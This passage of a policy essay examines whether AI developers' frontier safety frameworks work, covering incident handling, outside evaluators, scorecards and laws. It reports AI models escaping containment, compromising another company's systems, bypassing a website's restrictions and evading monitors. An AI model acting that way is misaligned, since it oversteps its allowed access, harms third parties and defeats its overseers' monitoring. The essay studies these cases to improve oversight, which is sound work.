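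These rules fill a gap that the July incident exposed. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards it already used for public models would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to the research models that needed them. The 2025 framework concentrated on release and large-scale internal use, so a company could follow most of it carefully and still leave its research systems unprotected.

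### What Google DeepMind's framework requires

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the September 2025 version, its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The company also has a more exploratory plan for models that might undermine human control.

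Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. The two companies looked at much the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, so we can learn little from a model's compliance with its developer's framework about dangers that the developer chose to leave out.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, which is meant to give it time to prepare. If a model crosses the threshold, staff draw up a response plan, which may include pausing development or release. Before the company releases a model that has reached the critical level, staff must write a safety case and a corporate governance body must approve it. The September 2025 revision extended this to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind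 had a written role for safety cases well before OpenAI did.

The escape clause in Google DeepMind's framework is broader than OpenAI's. Under the February 2025 version, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind can use the clause without announcing it or staying more careful than its rivals. The reasoning is sensible, because protecting one company's model does little good if an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere. But an outsider could find it hard to tell whether the company had used the clause or simply failed to follow the framework.

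### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that usually describes its safety tests. It published a six-page card on 16 April. Critics said the card had too little detail to show how the company had applied its framework, and Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its commitments from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, where companies had promised to be open about how they assessed and managed severe risks.

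In the spring, Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. After the letter, it said that it was honouring its public commitments and that Gemini models underwent rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

The first reply depends on the word "experimental". Anyone could use the model in Google's free app within days of its release, so the public faced much the same risks as from an ordinary release. The label makes sense when a few hundred testers have access, but here it mainly affected when Google had to publish.

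Google may still have followed the Frontier Safety Framework throughout. The framework mostly governs testing and safeguards inside the company, while the promises to inform the public came from elsewhere. The delay is good evidence of poor transparency, but not of Google skipping the tests or releasing a dangerous model.

The fuller report disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which users would have wanted to know earlier. Google judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level, but said it was speeding up work on safeguards in response to the alert. Either Google knew about the warning when it released the model on 25 March and told the public a month later, or it released the model before finishing an important test. The date on the internal test report would show which.

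Tests of later models had similar results. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards as a precaution. In November it published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's tests under the framework. The model had again crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the level itself.

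That report was a clear improvement on what Google did in the spring. Anyone can repeat the comparison for later releases, including the Gemini 4 models, by noting when the public could first use each model under any label and when Google published the results. It is harder to interpret one model after another setting off the same alert. The threshold may be giving useful early warning, or Google's judgment of what counts as reaching the full level may be shifting as the models improve. Google could test whether its evaluators apply the same standard by giving them the results of an old model and a new one without telling them which is which.

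### How to read a near miss

In a near miss, something goes wrong but does little or no serious harm. OpenAI's September incident was a near miss, but the July incident was not, because the models compromised another company's systems.

Supporters and critics of a framework can cite the same near miss as proof that its safeguards held or that they failed. A near miss is easier to judge if the company wrote down beforehand what its safeguards should do. OpenAI did this on 18 August, a month before a model gained internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports what happened next.

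| Step | OpenAI's standard in August | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system raises an alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Staff respond | Alert goes to the safety, security and research teams | Someone acknowledged it after 3 minutes |
| Run stops | If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Automatic stop failed; someone stopped the run about 2.5 hours later |

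Detection worked, but isolation and shutdown failed. For more than two hours, the harm stayed small because the model had limited access and was using it to work on a research question. OpenAI's safeguards deserve credit for ending the incident, but little for how harmless it was. A model with the same access and a more harmful goal could have done more damage in that time.

Detection had probably improved since the summer. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI began treating the July incident as a security matter the day after an internal service had become unstable and stopped. In September, an alarm alerted the company within minutes. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring between the two incidents, which may explain the faster detection. The company could check whether its July rules would have covered the September run. If they would not have, the expansion made the difference.

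OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This addresses the failure in September, but the 35 seconds don't include the time the monitoring system takes to detect the problem, which was up to 15 minutes last time.

A drill might have revealed the broken shutdown before a real incident did. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for safety drills, but in 2025 the company gave them lower priority in favour of having testers continuously attack its safeguards. Such attacks help find ways past the safeguards, but they don't necessarily show whether the alarm, the staff and the automatic stop work together when something gets through.

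Drills would also help estimate how many escapes go undetected, which a list of incidents cannot do. Suppose OpenAI reports nine escapes in a year, all caught by its monitors. There may have been ten escapes, of which the monitors caught 90 percent, or thirty, of which they caught 30 percent. If staff secretly staged 100 similar escapes and the monitors caught 90, ten would be much more likely than thirty.

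The staged escapes would have to resemble real ones, including attempts by models that hide their intentions. OpenAI's finding that Astra can evade monitors makes this more important, because a fall in reported incidents could mean that the models are behaving better or that they are harder to catch. OpenAI could also publish the delay between each incident and its discovery, which is another useful measure. In September it notified the Australian government that one of its agents had bypassed restrictions on a health statistics website in June.

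A company's response to a near miss is also evidence. OpenAI has promised to investigate failed safeguards even when no harm results, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. If the Safety Advisory Group publishes embarrassing cases as readily as flattering ones, outsiders could check whether the same kind of failure happens again after OpenAI reports fixing it.

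## How claims about AI safety frameworks can be checked

Most published checks of safety frameworks examine whether a company has one and what it contains. Fewer examine whether the company follows it, and hardly any examine whether the framework changed a decision or reduced a risk. Anyone can download a framework, but outsiders need the company's permission to read its internal plans.

### What companies have written down

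The simplest check is to count how many frameworks contain a given element. In March 2025, METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks then published. All twelve explained how the company would update its policy, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, and seven expressed an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

Counting published frameworks also shows whether companies kept their promise to publish them. Sixteen companies made this promise at the 2024 Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty published frameworks, and IBM and Samsung published similar documents. The other six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published nothing by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) listed them.

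Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

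The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the five companies that appear in both scorecards. "Existential safety" means readiness for extreme risks from future systems.

| Company | SaferAI: framework | Index: frameworks | Index: existential safety | Index: overall |
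|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | F |

The median score in SaferAI's study was 18 percent, partly because AI companies haven't had decades to develop their methods, as nuclear power and aviation have. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so most companies could do much better without inventing new methods. The gap was widest in governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

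SaferAI scored only what each company's framework says, so a careful company with a vague document scores worse than a careless one with a detailed document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also do well by defining a threshold but setting it too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is still a reason to give that score less weight.

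The Future of Life Institute's index uses more kinds of evidence, including company surveys and news reports, but its grades are harder to reproduce because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but a company could run an excellent framework without endorsing that call.

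One area of the index, current harms, does cover results. It includes safety benchmark scores and serious incidents, such as lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. But safety frameworks mostly concern much larger disasters, such as attacks that kill thousands of people, so a company's grade for current harms is weak evidence of whether its framework works.

### Whether companies keep their promises

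xAI offers a clear example of a broken promise. According to Stelling and colleagues, it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained them.

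Removing the thresholds broke no rule, because they were only in a draft, but it shows why counting broken promises can mislead. A company that relaxes each rule shortly before it would have broken that rule will have a perfect record. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. A useful record of adherence would therefore also list changed promises, with the date of each change and the company's reason.

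In a post about Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz points out that if companies could never relax a rule, they would never make a strict one. He wants a much higher bar for changing rules while a decision is pending. He also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it shouldn't. An auditor could look for rule changes made under that pressure by counting the days between each change and the first model it affected.

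### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need access to a company to check most of its promises. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, so they could verify that it kept its commitments and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a month later that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have desks and company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

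OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside them.

The terms matter as much as the access. The table compares them and also covers the terms of a lighter METR review that began before Anthropic's announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the lighter review's terms. The second row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

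| Evaluators | What they can see | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on misalignment at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive unpublished data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Their rights to publish are more limited |
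| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic used its right in the second case. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is better than a report with undisclosed redactions, but they still can't check the reasoning.

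The access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public claim and its private report, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Publicly, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private report, the best estimate was just under two and a higher figure seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public claim could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold, though the claim wasn't false.

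In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that they might have crossed the threshold. It helps that METR judged the two questions separately, because a company can fail to notice that its models have crossed a threshold without putting anyone in much danger.

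SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke all of its powers. Supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, are backed by a government.

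METR's published disagreements with Anthropic partly answer the charge of bias. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should help with staffing, but the objection about powers still stands. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The arrangement will be tested hardest when an evaluator finds a danger that would be very expensive to fix.

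So far these evaluators have mostly examined whether companies follow their frameworks and how high the current risk is. Neither finding shows whether a framework changed what a company did. But people with employee-like access may be able to find out by reading the plans from before a safety decision and asking who changed them.

### What the law requires

Three laws now build on safety frameworks, each with different requirements. Under the EU AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. This lets the regulator object to a framework's contents, whereas groups that publish voluntary scorecards can only give the framework a bad grade.

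California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

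These laws make adherence a legal matter. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation in California, and the law may encourage vagueness. A company can be fined for testing its models late if it promised to test them every three months, but probably not if it promised to test them "as appropriate". The maximum fine is also small compared with the millions of dollars that experts think OpenAI spent on computing to investigate its July 2026 incident.

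A company could satisfy all three laws without making anyone safer, but the laws can still help researchers by producing dated documents and incident reports that companies might otherwise have kept private.

### Where a figure of 10 to 25 percent could come from

According to a machine-written wiki, these policies reduce risk by 10 to 25 percent. To check a figure like this, a reader has to know which risk it refers to, over what period, and compared with what. A 25 percent cut in the chance that someone steals a model is very different from a 25 percent cut in the chance of a catastrophe.

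The next step is to look for a study that measured it. The percentages in SaferAI's study are grades for written commitments, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't mean that its policy removes 34 percent of a risk. The study comes closest to the wiki's claim when it says that better frameworks could bring a substantial safety improvement, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". To check the claim, someone would need to test that assumption.

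The Future of Life Institute graded companies' practices but did not estimate how much risk they removed. METR's reviews discuss how large certain risks are, but not how large they would be if Anthropic had no policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain. None of this research supports the wiki's range.

The range may be somebody's honest guess, and it may even be right. If it is a guess, it should appear in the wiki with its author and date so that readers can judge it as an opinion. A numerical range looks like a measurement, and other writers or language models can easily repeat it as one.

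### Why a quiet decade would prove little

Nobody could have obtained the figure by watching for catastrophes either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year without safety frameworks. A decade without a catastrophe is then likely whether or not frameworks reduce the risk. Its probability is about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰) without frameworks, between 91 and 93 percent if they cut the annual risk by 10 to 25 percent, and about 95 percent (0.995¹⁰) if they halve it.

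Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that frameworks halve the risk or do nothing. After ten years in which the harm does not occur, they should put the chance that frameworks halve the risk at only 51 percent. It would take about 600 such years for the odds to reach twenty to one.

A catastrophe would not settle whether frameworks work either, though people would probably treat it as conclusive. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 9.6 percent if frameworks do nothing and 4.9 percent if they halve the risk, so a catastrophe would favour the view that they do nothing by only about two to one.

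Studying more companies helps less than one might hope. If ten companies each had an independent 1 percent yearly risk, ten years without an incident at any of them would favour the frameworks by about 1.7 to one. But the risks aren't independent, because companies copy each other's methods and face many of the same attackers.

The real yearly chance is also unknown and will probably change. As models become more capable, the danger may grow even if the frameworks work well. A researcher who compared 2024 with 2027 might find more harm under stricter rules and wrongly blame the rules.

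### Tests that are possible now

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying events that happen more often than catastrophes. Together, the following tests could show whether a framework changes decisions and whether those changes make models harder to misuse, though none would show directly that the framework prevents disasters.

A company could write down dated predictions about what its framework will cause. For example, it might predict with 80 percent confidence that by the end of June the framework will have delayed a release by at least two weeks, or led the company to add a safeguard that was not in the product plan. Critics could publish their own predictions about the same events. If the company makes ten such predictions at 80 percent, about eight should come true.

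A prediction about what a company will do needs a deadline before it can be checked. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* predicts that companies will probably abandon their current plans for strong security because it is costly, and notes that the companies' own policies allow this. The criticism is serious, but without a deadline, a company that hasn't yet built the security can always say that it still intends to.

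**Decision logs.** Before each safety review, staff would record the planned release date, the planned safeguards and the reasons for them. Afterwards they would record what changed and why. An embedded evaluator would keep a copy of the first entry so that nobody could edit it later. After twenty releases, the evaluator could report in one sentence, for example, that reviews changed the plan six times and that staff cited the framework in four of those cases. The company would have little reason to redact that sentence, since it would reveal no trade secrets.

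A log could understate a framework's influence, because staff who know the rules will write plans that already comply. It could also overstate that influence if a team that expects the review to demand a delay puts down an unrealistically early date, so that the review appears to have achieved something. The evaluator could check the plans against budgets and bookings for computing time, which are harder to fake.

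When a company rewrites its framework, an evaluator could apply the old and new versions to the same model. If the old version would have required a pause and the new one only a report, readers would know what the rewrite changed in practice. The evaluator should compare the versions on several past models as well as the latest one, since a company could choose a single model on which they happen to agree.

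**Comparisons between companies.** Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. Researchers could measure how each company's safeguards change after it adopts a framework, as economists did with the chemical industry's code. Simply comparing the safeguards of companies with and without frameworks would be weak evidence of whether frameworks work, because the companies that have them are mostly richer and under more scrutiny. Researchers would have to start soon, since the new laws will make it harder to find companies without a framework.

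METR has shown that several rival companies will take part in the same assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report.

**Tests of safeguards by outsiders.** In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Cost is a useful measure because no filter is perfect, but one that raises the price of that help from $100 to $100,000 will stop most people. Repeating the test on each new model would also show whether protection is keeping up.

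To connect the result to a framework, testers could compare two models released together, one just above a capability threshold and one just below. Anthropic created such a pair in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4. If attacking Opus 4 took much more effort than attacking Sonnet 4, the threshold would be making a measurable difference.

Outsiders can test internal protections too. METR describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Skilled testers with inside access nearly always find something, so this alone doesn't mean that the monitoring is bad. If the same team came back six months later with the same amount of time and found much less, that would be good evidence that the company had improved.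 EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

**Near-miss reports.** Near misses happen often enough to be worth counting. Suppose a company has 20 a year and introduces a rule that halves the rate, so it should expect about ten. If the rule instead had no effect, the chance of ten or fewer in a year would be only about 1 percent, so a single year could provide fairly strong evidence that the rule works.

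The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and that the company detects the same share of them each year. The company could check the second assumption by staging incidents. Reports should also describe causes, because ten harmless software faults are less worrying than one model that hides what it is doing. In July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate cases where AI agents act against people's intentions. It covers the questions the researchers should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

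### What frameworks are for

People who disagree about whether frameworks work often also disagree about what frameworks are for. Some supporters see a framework mainly as a commitment, in which a company decides what it will do about a dangerous model before a finished product and a release date put it under pressure. On this view, the retreat from promises to pause is a serious failure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, says the companies have backed away from releasing systems only with safety measures that match the systems' capabilities.

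Defenders of the companies can reply that the people who wrote the early promises knew much less about AI than they do now. A framework could also be useful without binding anyone, if it leads staff to run tests and prepare safeguards they would otherwise have postponed. Stelling and colleagues similarly write that current frameworks may work better for improving a company's internal risk management than for holding the company to account. Better risk management would be a benefit, but it would give the public much less than a promise would.

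Others see frameworks as a step towards law, given the influence on legislators that GovAI describes. A framework could then be valuable even if its own company never followed it, because legislators could make its best parts compulsory. SaferAI's figures offer some support for this, since the companies' best practices combined would make a much stronger standard than any one company has adopted.

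This view has two difficulties. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement. Frameworks might also delay stricter laws by convincing legislators that companies are already handling the problem. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The least charitable view is that frameworks exist to reassure people. The sociologist Lee Clarke made a similar argument in *Mission Improbable* (1999) about what he called "fantasy documents", official plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle, such as an enormous oil spill or a nuclear war. Planners often made these documents convincing by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one, as if the methods for a small spill would also work on a huge one. The plans persuaded the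 public that somebody was in control. Clarke did not think the planners had to be lying, and the plans sometimes persuaded them too.

Parts of the AI frameworks fit this description. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lists no safeguards for Critical models. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for models that escape human control mostly consist of research directions. No company in the AI Safety Index scored above D+ for existential safety. Nobody has had to contain a system much more capable than its developers, so a confident plan for doing so would deserve suspicion.

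Other parts of AI safety frameworks don't fit the comparison with strategy tools. Filters against requests for help with biological weapons exist, and outsiders regularly attack them and publish what they find. Anthropic also described its filters in detail months before it needed them, so a written plan can lead to a working safeguard. Even a vague plan for extreme risks may be useful if the company admits what nobody yet knows how to do and funds the research.

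Clarke's idea is therefore more useful for judging individual promises than whole frameworks. For each safeguard a company promises, a reader can ask whether anyone has tried it under realistic conditions, who ran the trial and what went wrong. If the company can answer, the promise is based on experience. If it can only compare the safeguard with something easier, such as the filters on today's models, the promise may still be sincere, but it is the kind of plan Clarke was writing about.
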